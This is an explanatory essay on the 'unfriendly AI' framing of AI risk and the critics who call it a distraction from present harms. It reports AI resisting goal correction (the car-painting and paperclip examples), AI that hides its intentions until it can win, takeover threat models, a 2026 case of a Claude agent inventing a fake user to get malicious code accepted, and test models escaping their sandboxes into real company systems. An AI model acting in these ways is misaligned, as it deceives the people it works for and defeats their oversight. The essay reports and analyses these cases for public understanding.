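# Unfriendly AI as a framing of AI risk, and the charge that it distracts from other concerns

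## What does it mean to call unfriendly AI a red herring?

Unfriendly AI means a highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human interests, whether or not it is hostile to people. Some AI researchers think such a system would be the greatest danger AI poses, because it could kill everyone or leave people with no say over their own future. Others call that fear a red herring because they think it distracts the public and lawmakers from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and job losses, or from the companies and governments responsible.

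The dispute intensified again in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces this episode to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on September 8 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) appeared six days after the resignation. The terms used in the dispute are much older, and they cause some of the confusion in it.

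### Friendly AI and its opposite

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" after founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The nonprofit, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, was first meant to speed up the development of AI, but its focus soon shifted to worries about what a very capable AI might do.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the term "Friendly AI" to AI systems that can make "real-world plans in pursuit of goals", and defined it by behavior. A Friendly AI, with a capital F to mark the technical sense, benefits humans and does not harm them. It need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship, as long as it acts in ways that people would call friendly.

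In the glossary, Yudkowsky counts an AI as "unFriendly" if its makers did not use Friendly AI design principles, or if they did and the design then failed beyond recovery. Neither condition requires the AI to hate anyone, so a powerful AI built without any thought to Friendliness is unFriendly from the start, even if it was built for a harmless job.

The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), works through a case of this kind. Programmers give an AI one absolute goal, to paint cars green. The factory then decides it wants red cars. The AI predicts that if the programmers change its goal, it will paint cars red, which is a failure by its current goal, so it resists the change. The resistance follows from a fixed goal and an ability to predict, and requires no survival instinct or grudge against the factory. The institute's remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as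 uncertain estimates of what the programmers want, so that it would treat a correction as new information.

At the time the institute thought this would take little effort compared with building AI. But Yudkowsky later asked readers to replace links to the 2001 document with links to a newer chapter, and by 2024 MIRI had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction.

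The same introduction is partly to blame for the lasting misunderstanding that unfriendly AI means hostile AI. It treats "hostile" and "unFriendly" as equivalents, gives the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples, and only then explains that Hollywood gets hostile AI wrong. Later usage is clearer. *Unfriendly artificial intelligence*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, requires only that an AI can do humanity great harm and has goals that make the harm useful to it. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky explained that such a machine would be dangerous without hating anyone, because people contain atoms it could turn into paperclips and leaving them alive would mean making fewer.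 This reasoning rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same useful subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

Critics of unfriendly AI therefore have to address the risk from a machine that is indifferent to people. One popular dismissal, that machines have no malice or lust for power and so no reason to attack us, does not address that risk. According to an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, no serious AI expert is worried about an "evil" superintelligence.

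### From friendliness to alignment

After 2014, "Friendly AI" gave way to "alignment". The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in an essay of November 2014. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky adopted "alignment" in 2015, a newsletter and the Alignment Forum spread it in 2018, and Wikipedia's editors followed in 2020. It is uncertain who coined the term. In the discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one contributor at MIRI remembers Russell suggesting it to the institute in 2014, but another asked Russell in person, and he denied having coined it. MIRI wanted a neutral word because "Friendly" made the whole problem sound like a matter of giving a machine good intentions.

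Some philosophers still use the older term. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that even a benevolent superintelligence would rule over people, and that they should not want to be its pets.

The newer vocabulary has separate terms for several things that "unfriendly" covered. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. It comes in degrees and can occur even in a customer service chatbot. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct a system or shut it down. Misuse is harm that people cause with AI through negligence, recklessness or malice.

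"Existential risk" has the least settled meaning of these terms. In the broad sense it covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a permanent dictatorship. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) narrows it to extinction, because that is what most people in the debate are talking about. The paper also finds that both camps use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns of the danger, seems to treat the words as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, an AI executive who thinks the worry is misplaced, likewise switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". The broad sense suits this dispute better, since it includes some of the dangers that critics would rather discuss, above all permanent dictatorship.

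Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction. People may misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by creating a deadly pathogen, or an AI may pursue goals that clash with human survival. Unfriendly AI concerns only the second route. Someone can therefore take extinction seriously and still think unfriendly AI a red herring, because they expect a terrorist with a capable AI model to cause extinction first.

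### The rival concerns

People who make the charge have particular alternatives in mind.

- Bias: software that scores defendants, tenants or job applicants can treat some groups worse than others. Hart (2017), in *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, gives the example of programs that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime.
- Jobs: employers can use AI to replace workers or to weaken their bargaining position.
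- Surveillance: police forces, states and companies can watch far more people than human staff could follow, and Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* puts wrongful arrests at the top of its list of existing dangers.
- Misinformation: cheap synthetic text, voices and images help people to deceive voters, commit fraud and make fake pornography of real people.
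- Autonomous weapons: armed machines may select and attack targets with no human decision in between.
- Concentrated power: a handful of companies or governments may gain wealth and control that nobody else can check.
- Environmental cost: data centers consume large amounts of electricity and water.

These are usually called present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or is starting to do. The name fits wrongful arrests, which have happened, better than mass unemployment, which is still largely a forecast. In each case, people are doing the harm, or at least profiting from it, and the harm does not depend on anyone building a superintelligence.

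### Five claims in one phrase

The term "red herring" has no single canonical source in this debate. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, quoted by Hart, made a similar charge when he called superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting". A reader commenting on Hart's essay uses the exact phrase and names "automated totalitarianism" as the real risk. People use "red herring", "distraction" and "hype" to make at least five claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

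The most direct meaning is that the threat is unreal or remote. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Hart also quotes, compared fear of superintelligence to seeing better combustion engines and concluding that "warp drives are just around the corner". Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* responds to a proposed treaty with "You can’t ban something that doesn’t exist." The difference between unreal and remote matters because a threat that is decades away may deserve considerable effort now if preparations are slow, whereas one that can never arise deserves none. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* takes a position in between, describing checkpoints on any path to extinction that would show when the danger had become pressing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) concedes that extreme risks are possible but still puts other harms first, partly because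 researchers have limited resources.

A different claim is that the real danger lies with people and institutions, which could be true even if superintelligence is possible. Franzen worries less about AI killing humanity than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". The idea is nearly as old as Friendly AI. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, accused the Singularity Institute of overlooking the part politics must play in making AI safe. In an essay that readers discuss under the title *The real AI nightmare*, the AI to fear is one that does exactly what humans want. One reader objected that the phrase "the real X" sets up a conflict between goals that may support each other.

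Some critics also suspect that talk of unfriendly AI serves the speakers' interests. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that a warning of extinction can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Whether a warning benefits the person who gives it is a separate question from whether that person believes it, and neither settles whether the warning is true.

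The word "distraction" best fits the claim that talk of unfriendly AI uses up attention. In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with other scholars and AI executives, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its organizers wrote in TIME that the objection they heard most often was that the statement distracted from present-day harms. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. It is a claim about public attention, and it can be false even if unfriendly AI is a fantasy, because a baseless scare about superintelligence might still make people look harder at the software their employer or police force is using.

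Critics also say that talk of unfriendly AI leads to the wrong laws. Scientific American argues that regulation should rest on science that investigates "real harms", and Persuasion criticizes a treaty to ban superintelligence. Laws don't always follow public attention. A legislature may pass bills on faked images while newspapers are full of stories about extinction, and a single badly aimed statute can do damage without newspaper readers hearing about it.

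Writers often combine these claims. Two consecutive sentences in an Undark opinion piece contain four of them: the risk is speculative, prioritizing it distracts from protecting the vulnerable, talk of it raises the status of AI insiders, and such talk steers policy toward rules those insiders would like. A reader who agrees with one of the four can easily feel that all of them are supported.

Yet a person can consistently hold just one of these five claims. A state legislator might think that a misaligned superintelligence could well kill everyone within 20 years, and fear the machine more than its owners. She believes that the researchers who warn of this are sincere and gain nothing by it, and she has noticed that their warnings made her colleagues more curious about biased hiring software. But she votes against a bill on extinction risk because it covers only the largest AI models, and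 the hiring software runs on a small one. She accepts the claim about laws and rejects the other four. Neither proof that superintelligence is near nor a survey showing that the public still cares about bias would answer her objection to the bill.

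## Why might a superintelligence that does not hate us still be the main danger?

The case for fearing a machine that does not hate us rests on five claims. It is hard to give an AI exactly the goal we want. Making the AI more intelligent does not correct a bad goal. Almost any goal gives the AI reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. AI may become far more capable in a short time. If people lose control of a very capable system, they may not get another chance to regain it. Critics differ widely on which of these claims they reject.

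The paperclip maximizer can illustrate all five. In this thought experiment, a company puts an AI in charge of a factory and trains it to make as many paperclips as possible.

### From a factory to a catastrophe

The factory's owner wants paperclips to sell, but she also wants clean water in the town, a production line that stops when the warehouse is full, and thousands of other things that nobody thought to write down. The AI's goal covers only the number of paperclips. Swoboda and colleagues compare this difficulty to the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. If he had made an exception for food, he would still have turned the next person he embraced to gold.

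Current methods add a further difficulty, because engineers do not write goals into a large language model. They adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and they cannot tell from the numbers what goals have resulted. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare this with evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that evolution favored ancestors who sought energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. Similarly, the factory's AI might pursue something that merely accompanied paperclip production during training, such as a high reading on the counter at the end of the line.

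Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks a small error in an AI's values might matter little. An older argument held that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one element, such as our dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace answers that an AI trained on photographs almost never leaves the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory might. If AI learns values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining error may be no larger than the differences between one person's values and another's. She makes an exception for a system that recognizes it is in training and imitates the desired values until it is free to act on its own, because its values could be wrong by any amount. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI need not share our hopes for the distant future if it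 follows instructions safely and rejects every opportunity to go rogue.

The orthogonality thesis holds that a brilliant machine could notice that covering the Earth in paperclips is pointless and still do it. Bostrom (2012) gives the standard account in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and applies the thesis to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. This skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing cancer.

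Bostrom draws some support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Some philosophers would call such a machine irrational, but it would be just as dangerous.

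The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that engineers might find it very hard to give a superintelligence the goal they choose. So the thesis cannot show that AI will turn out badly, only that we can't assume enough intelligence would solve the problem by itself.

Instrumental convergence explains why a harmless-sounding goal could lead to conflict. The factory's AI needs steel, electricity and money, and it has to keep running to make paperclips. Like the car-painting AI in the Singularity Institute's example, it also has reason to resist any change to its goal. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the goal is even more basic than survival, because a program could accept deletion if an exact copy carried on the work. He allows that an agent might still change its own goal in some cases, for instance to win the trust of partners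 who can inspect it.

None of this requires an AI to fear death. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about AI with a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. That may be true of many such stories, but Bostrom also dislikes treating machines as people. He avoids the older term "AI drives" because it suggests a psychological urge, and points out that people file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

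Grace finds a more serious gap in the argument, which works best for an agent that takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal and cares about the distant future. An AI whose goal is to meet this week's quota has little reason to take over the steel industry. Another system might run the factory on thousands of learned habits and never search for strange new ways to make more paperclips. Grace expects some customers to prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that businesses are already trying to build more autonomous, goal-directed agents because they could be useful and profitable.

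At this point the owner can still switch the AI off. The danger grows if the AI becomes much more capable than the people around it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen quickly. An AI that is good at improving AI produces a better version, which is better still at making improvements, and so on. This is called an intelligence explosion. The factory's AI would have a reason to start one, because a more capable version could make more paperclips. An intelligence explosion could also begin without the AI planning it, because AI companies are automating their own research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls this his main short-term worry in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

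Grace doubts that a machine somewhat smarter than a person would far surpass humanity. Building the atomic bomb took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. People owe most of their power to shared knowledge and cooperation. This is a good argument against the danger from a single machine, but a weaker one against the danger from a hundred thousand copies of it. AI Frontiers points out that an AI can be copied almost at once, while a human adult takes about 20 years to produce. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating.

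The last claim is that people could not learn from the decisive failure. If an early version of the factory's AI orders too much wire, the owner notices and corrects it. A more capable version could predict the correction and would have a reason to order the right amount until nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, whose defects may appear only once it is out of reach. They also argue that engineers can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the lessons may not apply to the first system that could.

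Kraus objects that the book does not explain why there should be such a clean break between the two. If capabilities rise gradually, engineers can use each generation to make the next one safer, and society can react to accidents along the way. The "no second attempt" claim therefore depends largely on how fast AI improves.

If all five claims hold, the factory's AI ends up with better technology than everyone else, including its owner and her government, and it still has a use for more metal, land and energy. Humans would then be in a position similar to that of orangutans today. Few of us wish orangutans harm, but we clear their forests because we want the land.

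### What Bryan Caplan granted and denied

In their 2016 exchange, Yudkowsky asked Caplan, a skeptic of AI risk, which of four statements he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the orthogonality premise too full of jargon to judge. He agreed without qualification with instrumental convergence, including the example of a paperclip maximizer that hides its intentions until it is nearly certain of victory.

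Caplan rejected the premise that AI could plausibly gain capability very rapidly. He thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a long debate with Yudkowsky on that subject. He added that he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive, ten years later. By the end of those ten years, in 2026, companies were running driverless taxis in several American cities.

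Caplan also denied that the premises show there is a critical problem. He wrote that no creature or species is automatically nice, certainly not humanity, so the argument needs the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. He found that premise plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

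One reader saw a tension here, because if a paperclip maximizer can be deadly without hating anyone, a dangerous AI could come about by accident, with no malevolent government involved. Yudkowsky pressed a similar point in the comments, asking whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximizer smarter than us would be harmless, that it would never become much smarter than us, or that nobody would build one by accident. Caplan's doubts about speed are his best defense, since the police could probably deal with an accidental paperclip maximizer of ordinary ability.

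Those doubts are harder to hold today. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two researchers who disagree about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will soon produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of one before 2029 at more than 50 percent. Ege Erdil puts it at around 20 percent and does not expect full automation of work until about 2040. Even Erdil's estimate is far from Caplan's position that there was no reason to find the scenario plausible.

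### Would a clever machine not know what we meant?

A different objection is that if AI does become extremely capable, that capability would keep it from making such stupid mistakes. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacks a family of stories in which a well-meant instruction goes wrong. In the story that gives the paper its title, programmers tell an AI to maximize human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward.

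Loosemore thinks this story contradicts itself. The AI is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that kindness might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. We would question the sanity of a person who proposed that. In 2006, Bill Hibbard raised the same objection to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI trained to recognize smiling people fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that the scenario's AI is intelligent enough to conquer a galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human face.

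Loosemore argues that the stories assume an old-fashioned design, with an explicit goal statement and a logic engine whose conclusions no evidence can overturn. He calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". In his view, a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and its designers make mistakes. It would therefore take the programmers seriously when they told it that the dopamine plan was one of those mistakes, and he writes that the story works only if the machine replies "I don't care" instead.

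He prefers a design in which many weak constraints together determine an answer, much as neurons in a brain do, so that no single faulty goal can make the whole system go wrong. When he wrote, the only general intelligences were about seven billion humans, all of this kind rather than the logical kind.

Defenders of the argument reply that "I don't care" is the answer to expect. The factory's AI may know that the owner never wanted it to melt down the town's cars for wire, and it may understand her wishes better than she does, but this knowledge will change its plans only if its goal gives some weight to her wishes. A con artist also understands what the victim wants. Similarly, we know that evolution gave us a sex drive because it led to children, and we use contraception anyway. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an article for Forbes Australia, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural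 networks, made the same distinction between "being intelligent and wanting what we want" at a lecture in November 2026.

To make an AI care about what its programmers mean, Loosemore suggests a separate piece of code that checks each plan against their stated intentions. Yudkowsky called such checks an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI whose goal is to satisfy its programmers might find it easier to rewire their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks why an AI that has to consult people before acting would operate on their brains without consulting them first.

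The better reply is that programmers have to make an early system care about their intentions before it understands them well. By the time it understands them, it already has whatever concern they managed to give it, and if that concern is faulty, the system may have no wish for it to be fixed.

Loosemore was right about the design. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are much closer to the kind of system he preferred than to a logic engine. They are good at working out what a vague request means, so the literal-minded genie is a poor guide to what might go wrong. But Hinton and Christiano argue that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping. Christiano said that in one of the 2026 incidents, a Claude agent invented a fake user to persuade a software maintainer that its malicious code was acceptable. An agent that does this has understood the maintainer's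 objection and is working around it.

### Who holds the view now

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most extreme form of this view. In their September 2025 book, they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They give no date. They want an international treaty to halt all research that could lead to superintelligence and to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus finds such confidence premature because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or how society will respond before one exists.

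Christiano is less certain and much closer to the industry. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On November 9, 2026, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

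*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and he said that even if nobody did, a takeover would end human self-determination. If companies develop AI as fast as they can, he considers a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip".

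A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk for the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Field reports that Hinton, who hosted the lectures, admitted that he had expected superintelligence to take longer and that nobody yet knows how to control it.

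The people who hold this view disagree about whether AI can help solve the problem. According to Patel, Christiano gives each of today's approaches at most a 50 percent chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes that AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to offer useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

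### Why a modest probability might be enough

Someone who finds the five claims merely plausible may still think that the danger deserves priority. Most harms leave survivors who can learn from them. After a wrongful arrest, the police can release the prisoner, a court can award damages and a legislature can change the law, though no one can restore the lost months. Extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake, and people who had permanently lost control to AI would be unable to correct it. Trial and error, our usual way of making technology safe, would therefore fail. People would have to act beforehand, while the probability is still in dispute.

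The simplest version of the argument is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. There are about 8.3 billion people, so a 1 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to 83 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later. One reader of Caplan's exchange gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements even odds at best, arrived at about 6 percent, and concluded that we probably have nothing to worry about, although a 6 percent chance amounts to about 500 million expected deaths.

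But the same arithmetic can justify almost anything. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives. A one in a trillion chance of extinction would then count for as much as the certain death of 10,000 people, and a sufficiently terrible story, however unlikely, could take priority over funding a hospital. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but threatens an astronomical number of people. Tiny probabilities are also poor guides to action, because a precaution with a one in a trillion chance of saving the world may have an equal chance of destroying it.

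People who worry about unfriendly AI reply that the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny. Christiano speaks of 10 percent in a year, and Evan Hubinger of more than 10 percent within a decade. At these levels the argument does not need quadrillions of future people, because a 10 percent chance of killing everyone now alive already means 830 million expected deaths. In his reply to Caplan, Yudkowsky agreed that a bare "possibility" means nothing and that only probabilities matter.

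This answers the charge of Pascal's mugging, but it makes the case depend on whether the estimates are roughly right. They are personal judgments, because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate. A critic who puts the risk at one in a million has no reason to change her mind just because Christiano says 10 percent. The estimates also cover different outcomes, since Hubinger's is for extinction and Christiano's is for a takeover that some or most people might survive.

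How much priority an effort deserves also depends on what it would achieve. A program that cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent would save 83 million lives in expectation. If it didn't reduce the risk, it would save no one, and the same money might have freed some people from prison.

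## Is the threat too speculative to deserve attention now?

No AI takeover has ever happened, and some critics conclude that the subject should wait until there is something to study. Critics made this argument before today's language models existed. Two early critics accepted that AI might one day kill everyone, and one of them later changed his mind about how much this mattered.

### Two early critics

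In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote an essay attacking the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", his name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving the design safe will very probably wipe out the human race. IEET, a technology think tank, reprinted the essay. The institute had helped fund Goertzel's open-source AGI project, OpenCog, and for a time he held the title of director of research there. By 2010 people who shared the institute's views were filling the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail.

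Goertzel accepted that AGI could end humanity in the worst case. But he had never seen a clear argument that it probably would, so he put one together. It relied on the fragility of human values, a rapid intelligence explosion (a "hard takeoff"), and the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible and doubted the rest. He thought a hard takeoff very unlikely before some AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected gradual progress to that level.

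Goertzel also thought the institute's remedy would not work. A proof about a computer program depends on assumptions about hardware and physics, and nobody can define "friendliness" precisely enough to prove much about it. He had sketched a design that might be provably safe, but it needed an impractical amount of computing power. He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep other machines in check. His answer to people who avoided building advanced AI out of speculative fears was "you're killing my grandma", because it could cure diseases and people would die during the delay.

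Much of Goertzel's argument has held up. AI has improved gradually, and researchers have learned far more about its behavior by testing real systems than by proving theorems. His plan is weakest at the point where humanity must decide what to do next. He listed a pause among the options, but a few paragraphs later he wrote that the human race would never voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right about that, a pause was not a real option.

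Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that AGI might be too far off to matter yet, or less powerful than the institute assumed. He also suggested that even a very powerful unfriendly AI might prefer to bargain with people. He noted that humans would like to be rid of mosquitoes in many places but have not managed it, and might well choose an honest deal with them if one were possible. Readers reposted these doubts in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. Karnofsky added, however, that if these had been his only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong enough to justify investment.

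Karnofsky's main objections were to the Singularity Institute's solution. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he considers a case where the institute has designed an AGI with a friendly goal, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people have checked the safety argument and found no mistake. Karnofsky, who was more pessimistic on this point than the institute, puts the chance that switching the AGI on would still end in disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

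Holden Karnofsky thought there was a safer way to build AGI than the one the Singularity Institute was encouraging. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he calls a program like Google Maps a "tool". It compares routes, scores them and shows the driver the best one. It does not drive the car, and it has no reason to trick anyone into accepting its route. An "agent" makes the same calculation and then carries out the action itself. Since almost all software worked as a tool, Karnofsky thought we should picture AGI as a tool by default.

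The institute's director admitted that it had not answered this point in clear writing. A system administrator in the discussion gave perhaps the most practical reply. Once a program reliably gave the right answer, the administrator let it act without asking, because this saved work. The AI industry later did the same thing, moving from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out whole tasks. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. In that case, he wrote, the world would need security measures to prevent the launch of unsafe agents, and theories of Friendliness would be of little use.

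Four years later, Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) listed the risks of advanced AI as one of the three. He had assumed that experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, probably including the difference between tools and agents. He no longer believed this after getting to know the field better.

### Is superintelligence a myth?

More recent critics doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is even a coherent idea. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argued in a 2025 article that AGI is a myth resting on three fallacies. The first is the belief that machine intelligence can be general and unlimited. The second is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with their own goals and a wish to survive. The third is omnipotence, the assumption that a machine that calculates better than we do would also gain unlimited physical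 power.

The charge of anthropomorphism is wrong, since instrumental convergence does not depend on a wish to survive. The charge about omnipotence is more serious. Even a brilliant plan does not produce anything physical by itself, so anyone who fears a superintelligence needs to explain how it would get from good ideas to control of the physical world.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also separate intelligence from power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and then hospitals, banks and courts have to reorganize their work around those products, which can take decades where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give great power to a machine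 that interprets instructions as literally as the paperclip maximizer, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs. They advise making society more resilient to many kinds of shock, since no one can say which forecast is right.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals by next year. This reason applies less to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready, without waiting for regulators or cautious customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would also test an AI on small jobs first, but an AI that deliberately behaved well until it had enough power would pass every one of these tests.

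Computer scientist Cal Newport made the bluntest version of this objection in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written in September 2026, the day after Anthropic employees publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. If it is, he says, many key innovations are still missing, and making language models bigger will not supply them. AI companies reply that their models will find them. Newport considers this a stale idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without going into technical detail.

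One of Newport's readers went further and argued that superintelligence is impossible. Mathematicians have proved that any fixed set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Because people can sometimes see that such a statement is true, the reader concluded, no machine can outdo people at everything. Even if this is correct, it rules out only a machine that never errs and never needs help. A machine could be much better than any general, salesman or engineer and still be unable to settle every question in logic.

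A recent result in mathematics makes Newport's doubt about innovation harder to maintain. In the same week as his essay, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Credit is in dispute because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

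A clearer example is a proof OpenAI released in October that settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), cites a Le Monde article whose headline quotes the complaint "They have annihilated my field of research".

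So AI models can produce the kind of new idea that experts have sought for years without success. In 2025 nobody knew how to prove the Unique Games Conjecture either. But mathematics suits these systems unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, so thousands of agents can try an approach, fail and try again at little cost. A new way of building AI needs expensive experiments, and a plan to take over a chip factory could not be tried 10,000 times in private. The proofs remove one reason to think that superintelligence is far away, but they don't show how near it is.

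### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got out of their test environments and entered the systems of real companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that models at both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world.

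Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, treats the break-ins as a symptom of misalignment. He stressed that he was speaking for himself. No one had asked the models to break into these companies, he wrote, and researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Anthropic came to a similar view of four cases involving its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic called this behavior misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment.

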